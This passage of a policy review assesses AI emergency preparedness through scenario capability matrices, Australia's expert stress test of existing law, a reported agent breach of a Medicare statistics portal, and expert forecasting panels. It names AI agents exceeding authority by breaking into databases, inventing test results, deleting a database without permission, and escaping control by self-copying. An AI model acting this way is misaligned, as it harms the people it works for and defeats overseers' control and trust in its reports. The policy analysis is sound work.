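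At the other extreme, a power-concentration scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" needed none of the 13 capabilities. The authors suggest that their list is incomplete or that an emergency response is the wrong remedy. The ratings for power-concentration scenarios are also weak because raters ask what a good-faith government would do, when the government may be the one seizing power. Externalities cover only the harm from using a capability in the crisis and omit the chance that a later leader will abuse it, so an emergency shutdown power could look safer on the matrix than it would be in practice.

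### The federal gap assessment of 2024

Earlier researchers had mostly written a few scenarios by hand. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents three for the US government. In one, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research and loses control of the system. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar system. In the third, a company releases an open-weight model, and users bypass its safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, the researchers asked how officials would detect the threat and how they could prevent it or respond to it, and then looked for gaps.

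They found gaps at three stages. Detection depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share the results of safety tests. A developer that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone. Even if the news reached a government staffer, the staffer might not know whom to alert, or a senior official might not see why a model that was good at AI research threatened national security. By the time officials were ready to respond, the model's weights might be gone, leaving them few options.

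President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states have since passed reporting laws of their own, so that part of the assessment is out of date. The problem of passing a warning upwards remains more relevant, but it is hard to see on a matrix. A cell can record that a government needs to detect dangerous models, but it took a story to show how a warning could reach a junior official and go no further.

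However, the three scenarios overlap a lot. The stolen system has the same abilities as the one that escapes, and all three scenarios share the same background on developers, society and government awareness. In two of them, outsiders end up with the weights, and Wasil and colleagues think the government can do little after that. Unsurprisingly, their ten recommendations included protecting weights. The others included regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained operators, emergency drills, a dedicated preparedness office and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies.

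The last two resemble the pilot's emphasis on coordination, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Mengesha and colleagues took some of their functions from the 2024 assessment.

### The American and British precedents

The US government tried a similar method on a much larger scale after the attacks of September 2001. The Homeland Security Council wrote the 15 National Planning Scenarios, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) worked out what responders would have to do in each. When GAO, the congressional audit office, examined the work in July 2005, DHS had listed more than 1,600 tasks, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped these into 36 target capabilities, such as giving preventive medicine to a whole population. DHS had deliberately looked at the consequences of each event rather than its probability.

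Besides the 12 terrorist attacks, the scenarios covered an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out events that responders already knew how to handle, including floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) similarly justifies the emphasis on terrorism as a way to make up for the country's lack of experience with it. That argument is sensible, but the scenarios were still weighted toward terrorism, and some state and local officials told GAO that they doubted the mix.

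The mix of scenarios did less harm than one might expect, because resources such as paramedics and radios are useful after both a bombing and a tornado. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every type of emergency, and DHS officials estimated that about 80% of the tasks would be necessary whatever the scenario.

A scenario's presence didn't guarantee that the matching capability would make the list, either. One of the 15 was a major cyberattack. But when FEMA's *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matched the old list to its 2011 replacement, the new cybersecurity capability had no counterpart. (FEMA, the federal disaster agency, matched each old item to only one new one, so the old list may have covered some of this under another heading.)

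The federal government now uses 32 core capabilities instead of the target list, which Mengesha and colleagues write about as if it were still in use. Listing capabilities also doesn't ensure that anyone has them. In March 2011, GAO reported limited success in measuring preparedness with such lists. In December 2025, GAO found that selected states said they could meet from 12% to 90% of their own response targets.

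The American list was more concrete than the AI pilot's. DHS consulted more than 120 national associations and attached measures to the capabilities, such as completing an evacuation within 72 hours when there is advance warning. The pilot can identify the need to contain a model, but not how fast or on what scale a government must do it.

Britain's National Capabilities Assessment starts instead with what the government already has. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* describes it as an internal assessment of preparedness against reasonable worst-case scenarios, meaning the worst plausible version of each risk. In the 2026 round, a dedicated team supported by GO-Science challenged the assessment for the first time, as the UK government had promised in its July 2025 plan. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings" but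 hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check whether the exercise found or closed any gap relevant to AI.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate what a crisis would demand, using an imaginary government of average competence, while the British assessment examines a real one. Comparing their findings would show where the policy gaps are. But the official worst cases come from a risk assessment that looks two to five years ahead, while the Cabinet Office's 2026 report discusses AI among longer-term challenges such as lost jobs and deepfakes. The government is reviewing its risk assessment method and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027, which would be a good time to add some sudden AI crises.

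### Acting before agreeing on likelihoods

Mengesha and colleagues found in their pilot that most rules gave nearly the same ranking. They conclude that, if a fuller rating confirms this, a government could act before its officials agree on how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept.

The results support only the part about accepting risk. The team changed the rules but counted every scenario equally, and people who disagree about how likely the scenarios are would weight them differently. The team also recomputed the scores within each threat class. This is a partial test, because it shows what happens if one class gets all the weight but still counts the scenarios inside that class equally.

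In the invented matrix, warning the public beats the cut-off by 0.75 to 0.50 under the no-regret rule. If someone adds two more versions of the escaped model with the same ratings, the cut-off passes in 4 scenarios out of 6 and the warning in 3, so their order flips even though no probability estimate has changed. With explicit probabilities, the cut-off beats the warning whenever the escape is more likely than the pathogen and the grid attack combined. The lead agency stays first in every case because it passes in all the scenarios. A government can safely ignore likelihoods only for a capability like that, and only if no crises where it would fail are missing from the library.

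The pilot's library may not be neutral enough for this. In the pilot's comparison with the five GO-Science worlds, every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but few fitted Slow Burn, and the library as a whole was closer to Take-Off. An official who expects Slow Burn could reasonably say that most of these crises won't arise by 2030, which is a disagreement about likelihood.

Cost matters as well, and whether a capability is worth its cost can depend on the size of the risk. The two hypothetical experts mentioned earlier put the expected loss from an escaped model at £5 million and £500 million a year. A coordination office that cost £1 million a year and halved the loss would be worth having on either estimate. A cut-off system that cost £50 million a year would be well worth the money on the higher estimate if it worked well, but on the lower one it would cost more than it saved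 even if it worked perfectly. DHS had the same difficulty. It could list capabilities without ranking risks, but GAO couldn't see how it would decide which gaps to spend money on, and in the 2007 list DHS told planners to combine the list with risk analysis.

So the argument works best for cheap measures, such as the authors' first recommendations. Governments would choose a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which working relationships with AI companies and allies already exist. It would be hard to object to either on the grounds that the crisis is unlikely.

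These measures may achieve little without the expensive ones. Raters assumed that whatever a capability hands over to was already in place, so the high scores for institutional mobilisation depend on the institutions being able to act once mobilised. In a crisis that needs 12 capabilities at once, a government that had only named a lead agency couldn't carry out the response.

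## Australia's expert stress test of existing law

For its AI Legislation Stress Test, published in August 2025, the Australian charity Good Ancestors asked 64 experts whether their government's existing measures were adequate. For each of five threats, at least 78% of the experts rated them inadequate.

The survey came out during a political argument over mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Ed Husic, industry minister until the 2025 election, had proposed the guardrails. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, then recommended pausing them until the government had completed a "gap analysis" of which risks existing regulators could handle. The accompanying press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), presented the survey as an answer to the government's call for such an analysis.

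### Five threats and three questions

The experts worked in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. For each threat, they judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cybersecurity, defines the threats and illustrates each with a cyber example.

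| Threat | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent pursues the intended goal incompetently | An agent told to check a system's security invents the test results |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently pursues a goal nobody intended, or exceeds its authority | An agent doing market research breaks into confidential databases |
| Open-weight misuse | People strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded | Users unlock a model's hacking skills |
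| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives people specialist knowledge, such as how to build weapons | A model guides someone through advanced hacking |
| Loss of control | A system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself | A system rewrites its own code so that nobody can control it |

The severity scale had five bands. An event's death toll or its cost in Australian dollars was enough to place it in a band, and most bands also had a threshold for total casualties.

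| Band | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | under $20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | $20–200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | $200 million–$2 billion |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | $2–20 billion |
| Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over $20 billion |

The next table shows the share of experts who chose each answer. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55%, and the experts counted in the last column are also counted in the one before it.

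| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely within five years | Significant or worse harm if it occurs | Catastrophic harm if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
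| Loss of control | over 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The experts thought loss of control was the least likely of the five threats to cause harm, but potentially the worst. They expected unreliable agents to cause harm soon, mostly on a smaller scale. Their top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities. The organisers report in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) that the experts put the chance of moderate or worse harm from such access at 40–50%, compared with 10–20% for loss of control.

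The adequacy ratings are so lopsided that small errors hardly matter. On open-weight misuse, for instance, only 8% of the experts called current measures adequate and 5% moderately adequate. Finer comparisons are much less reliable. If all 64 experts answered every question, each one counts for about 1.6 percentage points, and the gap in likelihood ratings between open-weight misuse and unauthorised agents is about three people. That gap is enough to put the median answer for open-weight misuse in the "likely" band and the median for unauthorised agents below it.

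The threshold for moderate harm is also low. One botched software project at a bank could cost $20 million without hurting anyone, so it is not very alarming that 71% of experts expected unreliable agents to cause this much damage.

### From a rating to a missing law

A rating of "inadequate" doesn't identify what is missing, so Good Ancestors considered which regulator or statute would apply to each threat. The Therapeutic Goods Administration can deal with AI in medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aircraft, but the organisers found nobody responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. The same model can help one customer write a school essay and another plan a cyberattack, so it doesn't fall under any one industry's regulator.

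The clearest gap is in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. According to the organisers, the act covers AI infrastructure only if it serves the government or other critical infrastructure. The act might therefore not cover a data centre in Australia that trained a frontier model, however dangerous, for a foreign company. Good Ancestors proposed extending the act to all data centres that train or run AI models.

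The submission points to several other gaps. No Australian rule required developers to test models for dangerous knowledge or stopped them from releasing models that had it. Criminal law might be hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer for a user who asked only for something lawful, because the user has no guilty intention and the agent isn't a person. The government's crisis plans treated AI incidents as ordinary cyber incidents, although containing a model or shutting down a group of agents may require different steps.

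The survey adds little to the strongest of these findings. Anyone can check the limits of the infrastructure law by reading it, and those limits would be the same even if all 64 experts had called the law adequate. The legal argument about criminal intention is reasonable, but it would take a court case to settle it.

Good Ancestors wanted an AI Act that would make developers publish safety information and let a regulator enforce recognised standards. That would address the lack of rules for developers. But Parliament could amend the infrastructure law to extend it, and officials could write an AI crisis plan without legislation. High ratings of inadequacy therefore don't, by themselves, justify a new act.

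### Problems with the survey

Neither the press release nor the submission explains how Good Ancestors recruited the experts or how many people it approached. This matters because the charity helps organise Australians for AI Safety, which campaigns for an AI Act. Greg Sadler, the report's lead author, runs the charity and speaks for the campaign. Before the 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* announced a scorecard rating political parties on whether they supported an AI Act and an AI safety institute. The survey was therefore unlikely to change what its organisers recommended.

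The answers could still be right, since a campaigner can run an honest survey and people who study a risk tend to know more about it. But they also tend to choose their field because the risk already worries them. If the charity recruited mainly through its own network, the 93% may describe that network better than it describes expert opinion. The stress test agrees with the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, which found loss of control the hardest crisis to prepare for, but the two aren't fully independent. Justin Olive, who contributed to the stress test, was head of AI safety at Arcadia Impact, whose taskforce produced the pilot.

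The ratings are harder to interpret because all five threats are broad risks from general-purpose AI, where existing regulators are weakest. If the survey had included an easier case, such as a faulty AI system in an aircraft, readers could have seen whether the experts ever considered current measures adequate.

The threats also overlap. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model and using it to develop a weapon involves both open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities. Good Ancestors' submission treats an AI coding agent's deletion of a company's database as an example of unreliable agents, but the case also fits unauthorised actions because, by the agent's own account, it acted without permission.

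The survey asked 64 experts for an overall judgement, so despite its name it didn't really stress-test any law. To do that, a lawyer would take one case, such as the agent that breaks into databases, and work out who had broken which law, who could investigate and whether anyone could have intervened earlier. The experts also judged "government measures", a wider category than law. An expert could call these inadequate because a regulator lacks money or technical staff, which a new act wouldn't fix. Many of the respondents weren't lawyers, and the published percentages don't show whether the lawyers agreed with the rest.

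The organisers' comparison with other national risks is the least convincing part of the stress test. Australia has no national risk assessment, so they adopted the British method and concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. In the British method, however, likelihood and impact both refer to the same worst-case scenario. The surveyed experts instead estimated the likelihood of at least moderate harm, and then how severe the harm could be. An expert who saw a 15% chance of a $20 million accident, and only a tiny chance of a catastrophe, could have answered "15%" and "catastrophic". Combining those answers would greatly exaggerate the risk.

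The Strategist article offers regulators and security agencies Good Ancestors' method, definitions and scenarios so that they can repeat the assessment. An agency could improve on the original by putting the same questions to a panel it chose itself and reporting the lawyers' answers separately. That would test whether the results depend on who answers, although it wouldn't show how the original 64 respondents were chosen. The survey was also run only once, unlike the panels that update their estimates regularly.

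### The case for trying existing law first

The Productivity Commission preferred to rely on existing laws that apply whatever technology people use, because it feared that AI-specific rules would discourage innovation, as White & Case's *Australian AI Update* explains. This approach makes good sense because fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and a new rule written before anyone has found a gap may duplicate an old one. The government took a similar position in its National AI Plan. In the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it pointed to "strong protections" against many risks and said it would continue to check whether existing laws suited AI.

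Few people have tried to use those laws, so it is unclear how well they work. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, by academics critical of the plan, reports that there have been almost no test cases on AI in negligence, consumer, discrimination or administrative law. Supporters of existing law could argue that it should be tested before Parliament replaces it. The academics argue that the rules are fragmented and that it is hard to establish who is responsible when a partly autonomous system causes harm.

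The disagreement depends mostly on whether a country can tolerate the harm from failures while it learns from them. It probably can with unreliable agents, because most failures will be modest, some victims will sue, and courts and regulators can clarify the law as they go. This is a poor way to deal with loss of control if the experts are even roughly right about its severity, since the first test case could come after a thousand deaths.

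The reach of existing law also matters because most Australian businesses use foreign companies' models, which they can't inspect or repair. Sadler compared making those businesses responsible for the models' faults to asking drivers to install their own airbags. The press release acknowledged that both sides were partly right and recommended strengthening existing regulation where possible and adding new measures for general-purpose AI.

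### What Australia did next

The government accepted one of Good Ancestors' two main demands and rejected the other within about a week. On 25 November 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute. The institute was due to start work in early 2026, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. Australia had been the only signatory of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety without one. *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), the Australians for AI Safety campaign's own press release, attributed the decision to calls from experts since 2023 and to the government's existing commitments.

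The National AI Plan followed on 2 December, and the government used it to drop or suspend Husic's ten guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, described work on them as "on hold". A Senate committee had also recommended a single AI law in November 2024, but the government did not respond until April 2026. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay complained that the government had ignored physical dangers from advanced AI in its response and was moving far too slowly. Jay directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, so this is another criticism from within the AI safety community.

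The government changed course in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. In his speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, he argued that Australia could set terms for AI companies because they needed its land and energy, but that it had to do so before they built. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) describes other influences, including low public trust in AI, pressure from unions and the government's experience of banning social media for under-sixteens. A temporary American restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models also made ministers more anxious to protect Australia's interests.

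A real incident then exposed some of the gaps that Good Ancestors had described. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that the responsible department learned of the breach by email on 10 September, 12 weeks later. The case closely resembles the submission's example of an agent that breaks into databases while doing market research.

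The government commissioned the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* from the prime minister's department (PM&C). The reviewers criticised OpenAI for reporting the incident late and for the way it reported it. They also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious cyberattacks but were not designed for an incident like this. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so they didn't consider the wider policy questions early enough. Good Ancestors had asked for a separate AI crisis plan a year earlier, for much the same reason.

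The incident supports the survey's adequacy ratings better than its severity scale. The experts had given unauthorised agents the lowest share of "significant or worse" ratings, and the incident would have scored very low on a scale of deaths and dollars. But PM&C thought the immediate cyber impact mattered less than what the incident revealed about the country's preparedness. A government that ranked its gaps by expected damage might have addressed this one last.

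On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of incidents, or face significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the measures as a response to the Medicare incident. They resemble what Good Ancestors had recommended, but there is no good evidence that the stress test caused them.

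Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee was reviewing whether existing laws were adequate for AI, which was close to the gap analysis the Productivity Commission had wanted. The committee was due to report by 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), so the government committed to a regulator 20 days before that deadline.

The planned duties still need legislation. They would give one body responsibility for frontier AI, but would do much less about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

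## Regularly updated probability estimates from expert panels

Good Ancestors ran its survey only once, and most of its questions were too vague to score later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, built a panel to fix both problems. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month.

### Who answers and how the institute combines the answers

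*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) answer the same questions. The second survey had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

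Each question comes with background data and rules for deciding the outcome. Panellists give a probability for a yes-or-no event, and a low, middle and high estimate for a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

The institute usually reports the median answer. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and one puts it at 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The median stops one extreme answer from dominating, but it also hides that answer from readers who might want to know the reason for it.

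People who accept an invitation to forecast AI differ from those who decline. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed. This is a much better safeguard than any Good Ancestors published, although reweighting can correct only for differences that were recorded.

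### What the panel expects

The latest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June and based on a survey conducted in April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

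The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%) rather than 50%, and the chance by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are rough because the institute took each median separately. Even so, a 20% chance within 13 years is high enough to justify starting on the laws and hiring that take longest.

Repeating a question shows whether opinion has changed. In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But LEAP's topics change from month to month, so it doesn't give officials a monthly reading of any one risk.

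A panel's forecasts can also become outdated quickly. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score averages the squared errors described earlier over all of a forecaster's questions. It rewards honesty as well as accuracy. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 60% chance. If she reports 60%, she will score 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 90% to sound decisive, the two scores become 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected score worsens to 0.33. LEAP ties part of its rewards to scoring rules with this property.

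The 60% figure comes from the survey of August and September 2025. It was the median expert's probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. In November 2026, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, so the median forecast scores 0.16. The quarter of experts who gave less than 30% score worse than 0.49, and the quarter who gave more than 81% score better than 0.04.

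The timing is also instructive, because the experts had allowed 15 years and the proof took little more than one.

LEAP includes short-term questions partly so the institute can check whether accurate forecasters hold different long-term views from the others. Officials could then give the accurate forecasters' views more weight, but they would be assuming that skill at predicting next year's test scores carries over to events that have never happened.

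### Forecasts tied to scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks panellists to forecast the same outcome under different scenarios. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives median expert forecasts from two surveys held between May and July 2026, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

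| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

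A department testing a policy against GO-Science's Take-Off scenario could use the numbers in the right-hand column. The table also suggests why a measure that simply slowed AI down would be hard to judge, since the panel expects rapid progress to bring both a much higher risk of catastrophe and far fewer deaths from disease.

To combine the columns, an official would need to know how likely each scenario is. In 2025 the institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. It later corrected the wording, because it had asked the experts what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The 23% therefore can't be used as the probability of the rapid scenario, since a forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

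In a related pilot by METR (2025) and the institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society, given several hypothetical test results. Officials could use such forecasts to decide in advance how seriously to take a result, though 18 people are too few to base a trigger on.

### Choosing what to watch

Officials usually care about questions that are too broad to score, such as whether hostile users of AI are outpacing defenders. In *Future Indices* (2020), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed breaking each broad question into several smaller ones with measurable answers, putting those to a crowd of forecasters, and combining the results into an index that shows which scenario the world is moving towards.

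For GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, the cluster of forecasts might cover the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, the number of cyberattacks on hospitals and the share of businesses running open-weight models. One event, such as the release of a very strong open-weight model, could move all three forecasts, so an index that simply added them up would count that event three times.

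Officials might also receive precise answers to questions that don't affect their decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that the people who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

Conditional trees work backwards from a distant outcome to the earlier events that would be most informative about it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to identify such events for the question of whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to the forecasting website Metaculus (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). Metaculus has published the four most informative early events as separate questions. For each, visitors estimate the chance of the outcome twice,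 once assuming that the event happens and once assuming that it doesn't.

An early event is worth watching if those two estimates are far apart and the event itself is uncertain. If everyone already expects the event, they learn almost nothing when it happens.

### A worked update

The following numbers are invented. A government thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals using open-weight models will launch a wave of attacks on hospitals. It could spend £200 million to strengthen the hospitals' networks, and this would avert a loss of £1 billion if the attacks came. The measure pays for itself on average once the chance reaches 20%, because 20% of £1 billion is £200 million. At 10% the expected saving is only £100 million, so the government waits.

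It also tracks an indicator, which would appear in 80% of the futures where the attacks are coming and in 20% of the others. It is therefore four times likelier under the scenario. The easiest way to update is to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

- starting odds: 10% ÷ 90% = 1/9
- odds once the indicator appears: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9
- new probability: 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

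The expected saving rises to about £308 million, which makes the measure worthwhile. If the indicator does not appear, the same method lowers the chance to about 3%.

A government that never acts loses £100 million on average. One that acts only when the indicator appears will spend the £200 million 26% of the time, an average of £52 million. It will still suffer the attacks without warning 2% of the time, an average loss of £20 million. The total is £72 million, so monitoring the indicator is worth up to £28 million if the government can strengthen the networks in time after it appears.

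The result depends heavily on the estimate that the indicator is four times as likely under the scenario. If it were only twice as likely, the chance would rise to 18% and the government should not spend the money. An official who had started from 5% would reach only 17%, even if she agreed about everything else, so officials who agree on which indicators to watch may still disagree about what should trigger spending.

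### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Forecasters in 2022 generally expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that year, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the group's 2023 survey, that date had moved up to 2047.

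The record for 2025 is more mixed. At the start of that year, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 413 people. According to an analysis Epoch AI wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the survey partly tested the world view behind "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario and also built a tabletop exercise around its ideas.

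Three of the project's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of the 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did better than most at predicting results on a test of hacking ability, where models improved faster than the combined forecast predicted. They also correctly expected slower growth in public concern about AI than others did. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where they expected more progress than occurred. This error matters for their scenario because the surge depends on AI becoming good at that work.

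The project also graded "AI 2027" itself and found that measured progress in 2025 was about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. Its leading forecasters pushed back their expected dates for advanced AI during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026. They deserve credit for publishing revisions in both directions, but a ministry that had tied its hiring plans to their dates would have reversed itself twice in little more than a year.

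Experts still disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel rejected AI company leaders' expectation of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Differences between the panel's experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers on average, so a government can't resolve the disagreement by choosing which profession to consult.

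### Forecasts made by AI models

Surveys of people are slow, so the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to automate them. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a regularly updated dashboard of the median forecast from four leading AI models. In September, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Human experts had given 0.3% and 2% in response to a similar question. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

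The dashboard links risk to an indicator, the top score on an index of AI capabilities. Each model predicts that score six months ahead, then forecasts the probability of catastrophe if the score turns out unusually high. An assumed score at the 75th percentile multiplied the estimated 2030 risk by 1.42, to about 0.67%.

AI models are now very good at ordinary forecasting questions. One matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. In a contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was not statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to conditional questions, the kind planners most need. The models have probably also read a great deal of human writing about AI risk, so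 their agreement with the panel isn't independent confirmation.

### A Delphi study with much higher estimates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

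Experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 AI risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", where governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 risks. In the other, where they take practical and cost-effective measures, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. These five are more useful for finding policy gaps than the 18, because they are the risks for which experts think such measures would not be enough.

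The Delphi panel's probabilities are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, although it defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

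Part of the gap comes from differences in method. The Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, and it counts harms to things like democracy and privacy that LEAP's question leaves out. Its financial threshold for a catastrophe is also low. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so a few years of AI-assisted fraud might meet it.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, argues that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". This relies too heavily on the numbers. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. Some panel members also contributed to other work on policy gaps, including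 Greg Sadler, who led the Australian stress test, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who advised on the UK scenarios.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Results like these help to explain why someone might leave likelihoods out of scenarios, as GO-Science did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that catastrophic AI risks often involve deep uncertainty about both the course of a scenario and its numbers. The decimal point in a figure such as 21.5% can make it look like a measurement when it is an average of guesses about different things. Mengesha and colleagues left their crises unweighted, and point out that officials who trust a forecast can easily add weights afterwards.

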